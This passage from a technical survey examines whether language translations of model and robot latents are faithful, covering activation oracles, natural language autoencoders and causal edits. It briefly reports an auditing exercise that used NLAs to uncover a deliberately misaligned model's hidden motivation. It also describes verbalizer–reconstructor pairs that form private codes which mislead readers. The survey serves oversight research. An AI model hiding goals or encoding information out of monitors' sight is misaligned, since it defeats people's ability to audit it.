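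In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training questions so that recovering the text would help less. They split a model's written reasoning in two and had another language model write questions about the second half that are hard to answer from the text of the first half but might be answerable from its activations. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on their benchmark rose from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. They also report that, when asked why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning, the original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 from the last 50 activations, better than the same model did with the full text.

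Even their improved oracles often invent details. One remedy is to sample ten answers and accept the result only when at least eight agree. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 47% to 94% but left only 19% of the cases. It wouldn't expose the translator that always writes "the mug is upright", though, because all ten of its answers would be the same.

### A robot's translator is always a different model

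In the persona experiments, the translator was closely related to the target model. Karvonen and colleagues likewise applied each oracle to its own base model or to fine-tuned versions of it. A robot arm's model has no close relative that produces language, so its translator is always a different model with different knowledge, trained on text that the arm's model was never trained on. Someone also has to train a map between the two models' vectors, such as FOREWARN's linear layer.

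Li and colleagues had the most trouble when the translator was a different model from the one whose activations it read. A Ministral translator trained on Llama 3's activations scored between 0 and 0.20 on the six question tasks, compared with 0.41 to 0.84 for a Llama translator. The Ministral translator's answers were still fluent. From activations for a text about paella and the Balearic Islands, it concluded that the dish came from Japan. Li and colleagues acknowledge that better training might fix this.

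More recent results suggest they were right to be cautious. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, first train a translator to reconstruct the target's input text from one activation, then reward it for reconstructions that preserve the meaning, names and numbers. A separate model answers questions from the reconstruction alone, so a person can check what the translator recovered before interpreting it. A small Qwen3 translator reading Llama's activations scored 0.62 this way, while the best earlier method scored 0.49 with Llama reading its own. A translator from another model family can therefore recover much of a text. But the text was the target's input, so these scores don't test whether the translator can recover privileged information. Zhao and colleagues also list the language patterns the translator has learned among the possible sources of invented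 details.

Requiring a description to contain privileged information is sometimes stricter than a robot engineer needs. Someone who studies a language model already has the text it read, so a translation that repeats the text is of little use. But a robot's encoder discards much of each image, so an engineer could usefully learn that the latent kept the mug's position and lost its handle, even though the camera frames show both. A description of the position could be faithful to the latent while containing only what the frames show. The experimenter would still have to show that the content reached the translator through the latent.

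The following controls are proposals for doing that with an agent. Several closely resemble ones in the studies of agents and language models covered so far.

### Camera frames in place of the latent

An input-only baseline is trained to write the same descriptions from the agent's observations alone. To build one for the robot arm, an experimenter would train the same language model on the same labels, but give it an encoding of the camera frames instead of the latent. This baseline measures how much of a description can be inferred from the arm's observations, much as Das and colleagues' question-only agent measured how much the questions reveal about their answers.

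The labels have to be the same because tuning can matter more than the input, as the comparison between FOREWARN and GPT-4o suggested. The baseline also needs every frame up to that moment, any other sensor readings, and the arm's past actions. If it received only the latest frame, the latent could give better results simply because it retains information from earlier frames, such as the location of a mug that is now behind a box.

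If the baseline matches the translator, the descriptions may still be faithful. But their accuracy is not evidence that the translator has revealed anything about the agent beyond its observations, because an engineer could get the same text without reading the agent's latent states.

A gap in the baseline's favour is more informative when broken down by individual claim. Suppose the baseline gets the direction of a handle right 95% of the time and the translator gets it right 50% of the time, which is chance if left and right are equally common. Either the latent lacks the handle's direction or the translator can't extract it, and in both cases the translator's statements about that direction are guesses.

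If the translator does better than the baseline, the latent contributed something that the baseline couldn't extract from the frames. That could be better perception rather than a belief or a plan, since an encoder trained on a great deal of robot video may locate mugs more accurately than the baseline's image encoder. Questions about what the arm will do next are a better test, because two agents can receive the same frames and act differently. If the translator can predict which of two equally good grasps the arm is about to use and the baseline can't, the extra information probably came from the agent.

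### Latents from the wrong episode

Another control, which needs no new training, is to give the translator a latent from the same second of another episode and score the description against the original scene. Any claim that is just as accurate after the swap didn't depend on the latent. If "the mug is upright" is right 95% of the time with the correct latents, it will probably be right as often with the wrong ones. The accuracy of a claim about the handle might fall from 90% to 50%, and the claim should then match the episode that supplied the latent.

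Unlike shuffling the labels during training, this control leaves the translator as it is and changes only its input.

Li and colleagues' results show that this control can establish only that something in the latent led to the sentence, which may not be the thing the sentence describes. If one replaced the activations for Mohammad Aziz with another person's, the translator would decode the other name and infer a different country from it. Its accuracy would fall, as if the country had come from the activations. Similarly, a robot's translator might decode a coffee machine from the latent and add that the mug holds coffee. Given a latent from a scene without a coffee machine, it would no longer mention coffee.

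### Latents from an untrained agent

The experimenter could also give the agent random weights, run it on the trained agent's recorded observations and actions, and train a new translator on the resulting latents. A new translator is necessary because the old one wasn't trained on such latents and would probably fail on them regardless of what they contained.

A network with random weights can pass on much of its input, so a powerful translator can recognise objects that the network never learned to represent. If a translator trained on such a network scores nearly as well as one trained on the agent, the accuracy of the agent's translator is no evidence that the agent learned to represent mugs or handles. The agent may still represent them, but the experimenter needs another way to show it.

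Existing comparisons suggest that the result will depend heavily on the task. A random projection did fairly well in the test on robot policies, while captions based on an untrained image encoder almost never named the right animal. A large gap between the trained agent and such a baseline would mean that training made the content easier to extract. It wouldn't show that every sentence came from the latent, because the translator can correctly identify a mug and still make up the coffee in it.

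### A mug moved behind the robot's back

The last control creates the same kind of conflict as Li and colleagues' shuffled facts. The experimenter lets a robot see an object in an unusual place, waits until the robot turns away, and moves the object to its usual place. The latent still represents the object in the unusual place, but the object is now where the translator would expect it to be.

All the numbers in this example are invented. In a household, the mug is on the counter 80% of the time and on a shelf 20% of the time. Translator A reads the mug's location from the latent 90% of the time, and translator B does so 10% of the time. When they don't read it, both write "counter". In ordinary scenes, A is right whenever the mug is on the counter and 90% of the time when it is on the shelf:

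$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.98$$

For B, the same calculation gives $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. In the test scenes, the robot sees the mug on the shelf, and the experimenter then moves it to the counter.

| | Translator A | Translator B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes: correct | 98% | 82% |
| Moved mug: matches the latent ("shelf") | 90% | 10% |
| Moved mug: matches the world ("counter") | 10% | 90% |

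In ordinary scenes, B looks slightly worse than A, although it hardly uses the latent. Scored against the true location of the moved mug, B looks far better than A. Only the score against the latent ranks them correctly. The direction of the move also matters. If the mug started on the counter and ended up on the shelf, both translators would write "counter" every time and get the same score.

The middle row assumes that the latent still encodes the shelf, which needs evidence from outside the translator. The experimenter could send the robot to fetch the mug. If it drives to the shelf, its latent probably still encodes that location. If it searches the whole kitchen, the latent may no longer encode the shelf, and the experimenter should exclude that run. If people in the translator's training scenes often put mugs back on the counter, training on true locations may also have taught it to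 correct the latent, as with the shiny mug.

After an unseen move, the camera frames still show the mug on the shelf, so an input-only baseline would also write "shelf". This test therefore can't show whether the description comes from the latent or the frames. The experimenter could instead move the mug at the edge of the camera's view, so that the frames record the move, and keep only the runs in which the robot still drives to the shelf. The baseline should write "counter" if it notices the move, while a faithful translator should write "shelf". Li and colleagues suggest testing language models similarly, by collecting inputs that the target and the translator would answer differently and checking whether the target's activations change the translator's answer.

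## Rebuilding the latent from its description

To score the translators in the moved-mug test, the experimenter needs outside evidence of what the latent encodes, such as where the robot drives. Another approach uses the latent itself as the answer key. If a description contains what a latent $z$ encodes, a second model should be able to rebuild the latent from the text alone:

$$z \;\xrightarrow{\text{verbalizer}}\; \text{text} \;\xrightarrow{\text{reconstructor}}\; \tilde z$$

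The description scores higher the closer $\tilde z$ is to $z$, which requires no labeled data. Levy and colleagues trained their translator of agents' messages with a similar loop, from message to English and back.

The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert z - \tilde z \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert z - \bar z \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average latent. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

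Even a vague description can get a high FVE. Suppose a latent encodes only a mug's position along a 60 cm table, and every position is equally likely. The variance is 60²/12 = 300 cm². If the description gives only "left half" or "right half", the best guess is the middle of that half, which leaves a variance of 30²/12 = 75 cm². The FVE is 1 − 75/300 = 0.75, although the guess can be off by 15 cm.

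### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed this loop for language models and applied it to three of Anthropic's Claude models. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of a verbalizer and a reconstructor, and both start as copies of the target model. Training repeats these steps:

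1. Run the target on a text, save its activation at one layer and one word position, and scale it to length one.
2. Insert the activation into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word's vector. The verbalizer writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens.
3. Give the description to the reconstructor, a copy of the target that stops at the layer the activation came from. A learned linear map with an offset turns its last vector into the rebuilt activation.
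4. Adjust the reconstructor by ordinary regression to reduce the squared error.
5. Adjust the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

The last step needs reinforcement learning because the error can't pass back through a choice of words the way it can through a network's weights. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the better ones more likely.

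An unmodified copy of the target writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it has never received one before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with supervised training. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list the features that a language model would probably use to predict the next word. The verbalizer learned to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the lists. Supervised training gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

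The reconstruction error does not require the explanations to be readable English. In some early runs without the supervised start, they became gibberish while the FVE rose. Along with the supervised start, a penalty for drifting from the starting style helps keep them readable. The explanations get their form from the summaries, which were written from the text without access to the activation.

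### What the explanations get right and wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the NLAs on five tasks where they expected the activation to contain certain information, such as a user's occupation. Scores rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. A language model with the full text would probably do well on all five tasks, so they are more useful for comparing NLAs than for showing that NLAs are necessary.

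Bazzani and Mossing (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. Mossing also worked on the original NLAs. They asked Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to identify an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period of a book. The model received either the document or NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations for that document. It was more accurate with the descriptions under almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. The descriptions apparently included information that was in the model's activations but missing from its answers when it was given the document, which is the kind of information Li and colleagues looked for.

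Anthropic also used NLAs in an auditing exercise, in which an AI agent had to find the hidden motivation of a deliberately misaligned model. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language summary of the work, reports that the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with NLAs and in under 3% without them. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already held knowledge of the motivation. An auditor can use that knowledge whatever its source, but its presence in the weights makes the result weaker evidence that the activations supplied it.

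The explanations also contain many invented details. One quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket" from a prompt about a rabbit that did not contain them. Another named a chronicle that did not appear in the original text about Korean historical records. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check such claims, broad themes were correct more often than names or quotations. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, even as reconstruction improved.

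They then deleted claims from the explanations one at a time. On average, deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to judge whether an individual claim was true. Claims that recurred in the explanations for neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Anthropic advises reading the explanations for themes and confirming findings by other methods.

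### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a false explanation could score as well as a true one. Their example is an explanation that links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The link to those words may be enough to locate the activation. If so, the score might not change if the added claim were instead that the model is estimating the reader's social class. If the added claim does affect the reconstruction, training rewards it for where it moves the vector, whether or not it is true.

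The deletion experiment seems to count against Šekrst and Geld, since true claims helped more than false ones. They reply that all the deleted claims were about the input text, not about what the model was doing with it. They also point out that false claims related to the text helped more than unrelated ones, which would happen if the reconstructor responded to how close a claim is to the topic.

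Their definition of faithfulness concerns the part a state plays in producing the output, so they are clearly right that it includes reliance. "The handle points left" can help rebuild the arm's latent even though the gripper ignores the handle, and a perfect reconstruction would not reveal that the gripper ignores it. The loop might still measure the narrower question of whether a description is faithful to the latent, which researchers can test by changing individual claims in the description.

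### Trademark and copyright

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, did this with a released NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. One of its explanations contained nine claims about a conversation, including that it concerned trademark compliance. Changing only the word "trademark" to "copyright" made one claim false.

The size of the existing error explains why such a change has so little effect. Even with the original explanations, the rebuilt activation typically points about 22 degrees away from the real one. Changing one token turns the rebuilt activation by about 1.6 degrees, in a direction almost perpendicular to the existing error. For small angles, Pythagoras' theorem gives a good approximation of the new error:

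$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06$$

That is a rise of 0.06 degrees, the same as the average Denamganaï measured for fluent one-claim changes. The squared distance between unit vectors is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, so it grows from about 0.1456 to 0.1464, or by half a percent. An explanation of a different conversation raised the error by 23.86 degrees. Lightly paraphrasing a true explanation, while keeping every claim, raised it by 1.78 degrees, far more than making one claim false did.

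Denamganaï then tested whether the reconstructor could still be used to identify the right explanation. The original explanation gave a closer reconstruction than explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When compared with versions that had one claim changed, it gave the closer reconstruction only 60.2% of the time. The 95% interval, based on 35 conversations, runs from 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

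This test favours the NLA in one way, because it compares the reconstructor's output with the real activation, which a person reading the explanation never has. But it may also be too harsh, because Denamganaï assumes that the original explanation is true, and NLAs invent many details. If "trademark" was already wrong, replacing it with "copyright" need not make the explanation any worse, and such pairs would pull the result towards 50%.

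### Why a claim can carry so little weight

An invented example shows how a claim can have little effect on the score. Suppose a robot's latent has a total variance of 100, and one of its coordinates, $c$, is +1 when the mug is upright and −1 when it is on its side. The two cases are equally common, so $c$ accounts for 1% of the variance.

The verbalizer gets the claim right with probability $p$. A reconstructor that minimises squared error learns to return the average of $c$ for each wording, which is $2p - 1$ for "upright" and $1 - 2p$ for "on its side". If the mug is upright, the true wording leaves a squared error of $4(1-p)^2$ in this coordinate and the false one leaves $4p^2$. Reversing the claim therefore lowers the description's score by

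$$\frac{4p^2 - 4(1-p)^2}{100} = 0.04\,(2p-1)$$

If the verbalizer gets a claim right 60% of the time, reversing the claim lowers the score by 0.008, for example from 0.700 to 0.692. If it is right half the time, the reconstructor has learned to ignore the claim, and reversing it doesn't change the score. The verbalizer then gets no reward for making the claim more accurate. This could be part of why training didn't reduce the invented details, though nobody has shown that it is.

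*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured the effect of reversing claims on a larger scale, also with an NLA for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. A second language model changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, to false alternatives. The original explanations scored 0.84 on a cosine similarity rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 2.1% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05, and 4.2% lowered it by more than 0.02.

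Dingeto calls the 2% a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Many of the details may also be missing from the activations, since linear probes recovered specific facts about a third as well as the general topic. If so, the verbalizer's fault is that it wrote details with little information to base them on.

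Other changes to the explanations support the view that the score depends mostly on the topic:

| Change to the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Hide the function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Hide the content words | 0.04 |

### Private codes

A false claim can also raise the score if the verbalizer and reconstructor develop a private code. Dingeto found this in small models trained on invented stories, where the right answers were known exactly. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the verbalizer described her at a market with a mirror. The reconstruction still scored 0.94. Replacing "market" with another place lowered the score by 0.10, so the reconstructor was using the false word as a signal.

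Such codes appeared in all five standard runs, although the verbalizers had started with correct descriptions. A second reconstructor, trained without any of the verbalizer's text, used the true words but made little use of the false ones, so it offers a practical check for codes.

Larger NLAs show little sign of the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, reordered their points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. When an outside model reworded the explanations in Denamganaï's study, the median rewrite moved the reconstruction by only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's reconstruction. A few rewrites moved it much further, and they were not easy to identify from their wording.

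Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, trains the target model together with small linear networks that predict chosen content from its activations. The prediction errors update the target as well as the networks, much like the language losses for world models. In the story models, new NLAs then stated the chosen content correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, the share of correct words rose from 6% to 44%. A separate probe judged the claims more reliably than the NLA wrote them, so Dingeto recommends checking the text against such probes. RECAP only works for content the designer chose in advance.

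### A better score and a less useful description

Bazzani and Mossing followed twelve NLAs through training. Every test score improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, the NLAs got worse at revealing a book's period or the technique the model had used on a mathematics problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may drop information that would help an auditor and use the space for information that is more useful for rebuilding the activation.

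Quoting the input is one way to do that. An NLA given the activations from twelve consecutive positions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor trained on just the last twelve tokens of the text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, while the NLA reached about 0.8. Any FVE for a robot would need a similar baseline, such as the score of a reconstructor that receives a VLM's caption of the camera frame.

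They also tried rewarding the verbalizer for true claims and penalising false ones, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague. For a text about a Korean-language event at Cornell, the standard NLA named the wrong universities, while the one with the extra reward mentioned only a "likely university setting". Adding the reward for just the last 50 rounds made the claims substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer. But the judge checked claims against the document and four sampled continuations of it, and gave no credit for claims about the model's inner state.

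### What would change for a world model

All these NLAs describe language models, and the method depends on that. A copy of a language model can already write, and when it processes a description of a Korean chronicle, its activations probably resemble those for the chronicle. A world model takes images and actions, so a copy of it can neither write a description nor turn one back into a latent.

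A separate language model could serve as the verbalizer, with a trained projection like FOREWARN's. The reconstructor would need the opposite map, from text to the world model's latents. GenRL's connector similarly turns a prompt's embedding into latents for a simulated robot. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a verbalizer doesn't have to be a copy of its target, but both of their models had learned from text.

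The initial supervised training would need a text description of each latent. A VLM could caption the camera frames, but its captions might include guesses, such as that the mug is ceramic or holds coffee. The penalty that keeps the verbalizer close to its starting style would help preserve these guesses, and the reconstruction error would do little to remove them if they barely changed the rebuilt latent.

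Positions and distances are a further difficulty. If a description divides the 60-centimetre table into $k$ equal zones, the FVE for the mug's position is $1 - 1/k^2$:

| Zones | Largest error | FVE for the position |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 cm | 0.750 |
| 6 | 5 cm | 0.972 |
| 30 | 1 cm | 0.999 |

Reducing the largest error from five centimetres to one may determine whether the gripper closes on the mug, but it raises the score for position by less than 0.03. If position makes up 1% of the latent's variance, the total score rises by less than 0.0003. The verbalizer could write "14 cm", but the score would barely reward it for getting the number right.

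A latent may also have too many independent directions to describe in a short text. LeWorldModel's training pushes the 192 numbers in its latent towards equal spread in all directions. If this succeeded completely, a description that fixed ten directions exactly and left out the rest would have an FVE of 10/192, or about 0.05, even if those ten included everything an engineer wants to know. To get a high score, the verbalizer would have to write something closer to a list of numbers. A designer could give more weight to errors in the directions that affect the robot's behaviour, but would first have to find those directions by experimenting on the agent.

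A factuality reward is easy to add in a simulator, which has a record of the true state, but like training on true labels, it would penalise a faithful description of the agent's mistakes. A simulator does make one better test possible. Language researchers can write "copyright" in place of "trademark", but it is hard for them to obtain the activation that would match the new explanation and differ in nothing else. In a simulator, an experimenter can create two scenes that differ only in whether the mug is upright, and run the encoder on both to get $z_A$ and $z_B$. If $d_A$ and $d_B$ are two descriptions that differ only in that claim, and $R$ is the reconstructor, the test is whether

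$$R(d_A) - R(d_B) \quad\text{points the same way as}\quad z_A - z_B$$

Subtracting the two reconstructions cancels any error they share, so that error can't hide the effect of the claim as the 22-degree error did. If the directions agree, the reconstructor has connected the words to the right change in the latent, and the experimenter can check whether the verbalizer writes "upright" for $z_A$ and "on its side" for $z_B$. If $z_A$ and $z_B$ are nearly identical, the latent hardly encodes the difference, and a faithful description would leave it out.

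## Did the agent act on what the description says?

Even a description that lets a second model rebuild the latent exactly may mention content the agent doesn't rely on, like the direction of the mug's handle. Experiments on agents that send each other messages show that information can be present but unused.

### Messages that the receiver ignores

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of agents on small games. Each agent has two, four or eight actions, and a table gives its reward for every combination of its own action and its partner's. Both agents can read both tables, which change at random every round. They take turns sending one symbol, then act at the same time. Their interests partly overlap, so knowing what the partner is about to do would often help.

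Lowe and colleagues distinguish *positive signalling*, where messages depend on what the sender observes or does, from *positive listening*, where messages change what the receiver does. Their main measure of signalling is *speaker consistency*, the mutual information between the sender's message $m$ and the action $a$ that the sender then takes:

$$SC = \sum_{a,m} p(a,m)\,\ln\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

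It is zero if the message gives no information about the action. To measure listening, they propose the *causal influence of communication* (CIC), which applies the same formula to the message and the receiver's action. Here the probabilities come from an intervention in which the experimenter keeps one game fixed, gives the receiver each possible symbol in turn, and records how its action probabilities change. CIC is the average over many games.

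An earlier measure pooled the games before comparing messages with responses, which can hide listening altogether. Suppose the sender always announces its action truthfully and the receiver always chooses the best response. Because the payoffs are random, the best response to "I will take action 1" is action 1 in half the games and action 2 in the other half. The pooled measure is then zero, even though the receiver uses every message. Similarly, a robot arm that expects a mug to slip may tighten its grip in one scene and let go in another, so the effect of that expectation has to be measured scene by scene.

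| | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker consistency, normal training | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Speaker consistency, receiver gets random symbols | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Speaker consistency, message output never trained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Speaker consistency, separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Games in which the message had almost no effect on the receiver | 89.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |

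The last row counts games whose CIC was within 2% of the minimum. (The published minimum for four symbols is 1.386, which is ln 4, whereas the formula gives zero for messages without effect, so the values seem to include a constant.)

The symbols did carry information about what the sender would do, but the receiver hardly ever acted on them. Lowe and colleagues also replaced every message with a random symbol throughout training (second row), and the senders' symbols still matched their actions just as well, so the match doesn't depend on the receiver listening. The likely cause is that the network computes both the message and the action from the same last layer. To choose an action, the network has to separate its inputs by action in that layer, so even an untrained message output tends to give different symbols for different actions. When separate networks computed the message and the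 action, the match almost disappeared. The receiver also had little to gain by listening, because the payoff tables already contained the information. A predictor of the partner's action was about as accurate without the message as with it.

If such a symbol is translated as "I will take the first action", the translation could be correct and still explain nothing about the receiver. The belief criterion in *Translating Neuralese* would not reveal this, because it describes what an ideal listener could infer. Lowe and colleagues don't claim that the problem is common, and agents can learn to listen. In *Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020), a listener with a world model became more sensitive to messages once its reward rose above what it could get without them.

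### Content that stays unused inside one agent

The policy or planner may use only part of the latent state it receives from the encoder. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studied a network that solves puzzles by pushing boxes. Most of the probes read their content accurately from the network's hidden state. When the experimenters used the same probes to edit the hidden state, only the probe for the boxes' directions strongly affected the agent's actions. The probe for the agent's own directions had a mild effect, and most of the others had little.

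*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compared LeWorldModel with three variants on a block-pushing task. Linear probes recovered the physical state about equally well from all four, explaining 89% to 90% of the variance, but the planners' success rates ranged from 49% to 93%. Descriptions based on those probes would have been nearly the same for planners that performed very differently.

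A feature can predict an agent's behaviour without helping to cause it. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) sorted the internal features of seven robot policies into memorised, reactive and predictive. A feature can count as predictive if, for instance, its activation correlates with later actions. That correlation doesn't show that the policy acts on the feature, because the senders' symbols also correlated with later actions even though no agent acted on them.

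### Removing a claim from the latent

Suppose a translator reads a robot arm's latent state and writes "the mug will slip". The following test checks whether the arm relies on that content:

1. Save the latent $z$ and the action $\pi(z)$ that the agent takes. If the agent samples its actions, fix the random numbers so that the same latent always gives the same action.
2. Find an edit $\delta$ such that the translator no longer makes the claim about $z + \delta$, while its other claims stay as they were.
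3. Give the policy or planner $z + \delta$ in place of $z$ and record the new action.
4. Do the same with a random edit $\varepsilon$ of the same length.
5. Repeat for many moments at which the translator makes the claim.

The result is the difference

$$\Delta = P\big[\pi(z+\delta) \neq \pi(z)\big] - P\big[\pi(z+\varepsilon) \neq \pi(z)\big], \qquad \lVert\varepsilon\rVert = \lVert\delta\rVert$$

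Robot movements vary continuously, so the experimenter has to decide beforehand what counts as a different action, such as a change in grip force above some threshold. Here are invented results for two agents, with 100 trials of each kind:

| | Action changed after removing the claim | Action changed after a random edit | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 12 | 10 | 2 points (−7 to 11) |
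| Agent B | 60 | 10 | 50 points (39 to 61) |

For agent A, the test gives no reason to think that the arm acts on the expected slip, so "it gripped harder because the mug will slip" would be a plausible-sounding explanation that the test doesn't support. A small effect is still possible, and narrowing the margin of error to two percentage points would take about 1,900 trials of each kind. Agent B clearly acts on something that the edit changed. In the 40 trials where its action stayed the same, the arm may have had another reason for that action, such as a very heavy mug. If the arm grips harder because it expects a slip, removing that expectation should loosen the grip, so the direction of the change is also worth checking.

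A random edit is a rather weak comparison because it is spread across all the directions of the latent, most of which the policy may ignore. An edit along almost any direction that matters to the policy could therefore outperform it. A stricter control is an edit of equal size that removes some other claim, such as "the handle points left".

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, used both kinds of control on a world model that predicts how two discs move and collide. They wanted to change one disc's velocity in the model's 192-number hidden state. They took pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in that velocity, computed the differences between the hidden states, and found a few directions that captured most of those differences. An edit has the form

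$$z^* = z + U_r c$$

where the columns of $U_r$ are the $r$ directions and $c$ depends on the requested change. They applied the edit once and let the model predict twelve steps by itself. With four directions, the predicted motion followed the intended new path and met the criteria they had set in advance, including the comparisons with random and wrong-target edits. Edits to a disc's position failed the controls for specificity, even though position seems no harder to describe than velocity.

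The model had no policy, so this experiment tested whether an edit changes a prediction rather than an action. With a planner that relies on such predictions, one could test the effect on actions by editing the latent before the planner compares its candidate actions and checking whether it picks a different one.

### How an edit can mislead

An edit can produce a latent that no observation would produce. The policy never trained on such vectors, so its action may change simply because the input is unusual. Lowe and colleagues similarly warn that setting all messages to zero can make a network fail even if the messages carried nothing useful. Random edits control for this only if they are as unusual as the targeted ones. The experimenter can measure how far each edited latent lies from the nearest recorded ones, or replace the original latent with one from a matching simulated scene in which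 the mug doesn't slip. *DiMaS* (2026), a method for steering robot policies, replaces the usual fixed shift with an edit based on matching distributions of internal vectors.

The opposite error occurs when an edit changes the translation but leaves the content in the latent. Suppose one coordinate $s$ of the latent is 1 when the arm expects a slip and 0 when it doesn't, and another coordinate $u$ has no effect on the arm and is normally 0. The translator has learned to write "the mug will slip" if $s + 3u > 0.5$, and the policy grips harder if $s > 0.5$. Starting from $s = 1$ and $u = 0$, the smallest edit that removes the sentence changes $s$ to 0.95 and $u$ to −0.15. The arm still grips harder, so the test wrongly suggests that it doesn't rely on the expected slip. A second translator, trained separately, would probably still report the slip, which would reveal the error.

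Agents can also store content redundantly. If two coordinates both encode the slip, and the policy grips harder when either is high, removing one has no effect. A recurrent agent may also recover the content from the next camera image, a moment after the edit. To remove redundant copies, one can repeatedly train a new translator on the edited latents and remove the content it detects, until no translator can detect any. However, each edit moves the latent further from those that normally occur in the agent.

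Edits can also remove too much. If slippery mugs in training were usually wet, an edit meant to remove "will slip" may also remove "wet", and the arm may be responding to the water. The translator's other claims give some protection against this, but only for content it mentions.

The Sokoban study gives another reason to be cautious about negative results. The network sometimes did not follow an edited direction because doing so would have pushed a box against a wall, from which the box could not reach its target. In these cases, the network seems to have used the edited content and then ruled out the move for another reason. The study therefore also reports a best-case effect that allows for such cases.

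### Edits in robot policies

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, come close to testing whether verbal labels for internal states match behaviour. Each neuron in certain layers of these models adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the network's running state. The researchers labelled each neuron with the words its vector makes more likely. They then grouped neurons by the meaning of their labels, such as "slow" or "fast", and held a group's activations at a fixed value while the robot worked.

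In simulation, the "fast" groups moved the robot's hand 28% further on average than the "slow" groups, though the effect varied widely between settings. A test on a physical arm compared each edit with no edit and with raising randomly chosen neurons, over ten runs. The "low" edit gave the lowest paths and the "slow" edit the slowest movements, while random edits made little difference. The "high" and "fast" edits also made little difference, possibly because the arm's normal path was already high and fast.

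For the speed test, they computed every version's next movement at each step but let the arm carry out only the unedited one. All the versions therefore responded to the same situations, and only the edits differed. However, the test could not show how the edits would have affected the arm's behavior over a whole task.

These edits add content, whereas the test above removes it. Adding "slow" shows that the network can act on that content, but not that the content was active when the arm moved slowly without the edit. An explanation of that slow movement would need to show that the content was active at the time.

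Several papers refine the edits. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) states that predicting a feature from a representation doesn't establish that the representation can steer behaviour. It shifts the representation along the direction that a linear readout uses, and larger shifts changed the robot's movements more. But the readouts predicted the movements themselves, so the result provides little evidence about claims such as "the mug will slip". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) keeps the physical scene fixed and changes only the vector that reaches the part of the network that produces movements. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) combines internal edits with changes to the robot's inputs.

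Editing latents can also suggest that a policy leaves some of their useful content unused. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, recorded a policy's activations in successful and failed attempts, and filtered new activations to strengthen the directions typical of success. Success rates rose by over 20 percentage points on average in simulation and over 40 on real robots, where they ran 15 trials per task. They infer that the latents contain task knowledge that the part of the policy that produces movements doesn't fully use. If so, a translator could correctly describe a good grasp that the arm then fails to make. However, the filter may also help by damping disturbances, which wouldn't require unused knowledge.

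All these policies take written instructions and most build on vision-language models, so words like "slow" may be easier to find in them than in an agent that never learned language. None of the studies takes a translator's sentence about a particular moment and removes what it claims from the policy's internal state. When the text is used to choose the action, as FOREWARN's narrations are, the experimenter can edit words instead of vectors. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports that written reasoning strongly influences a policy's decision when the policy generates the reasoning before the action.

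### What a driving network attended to

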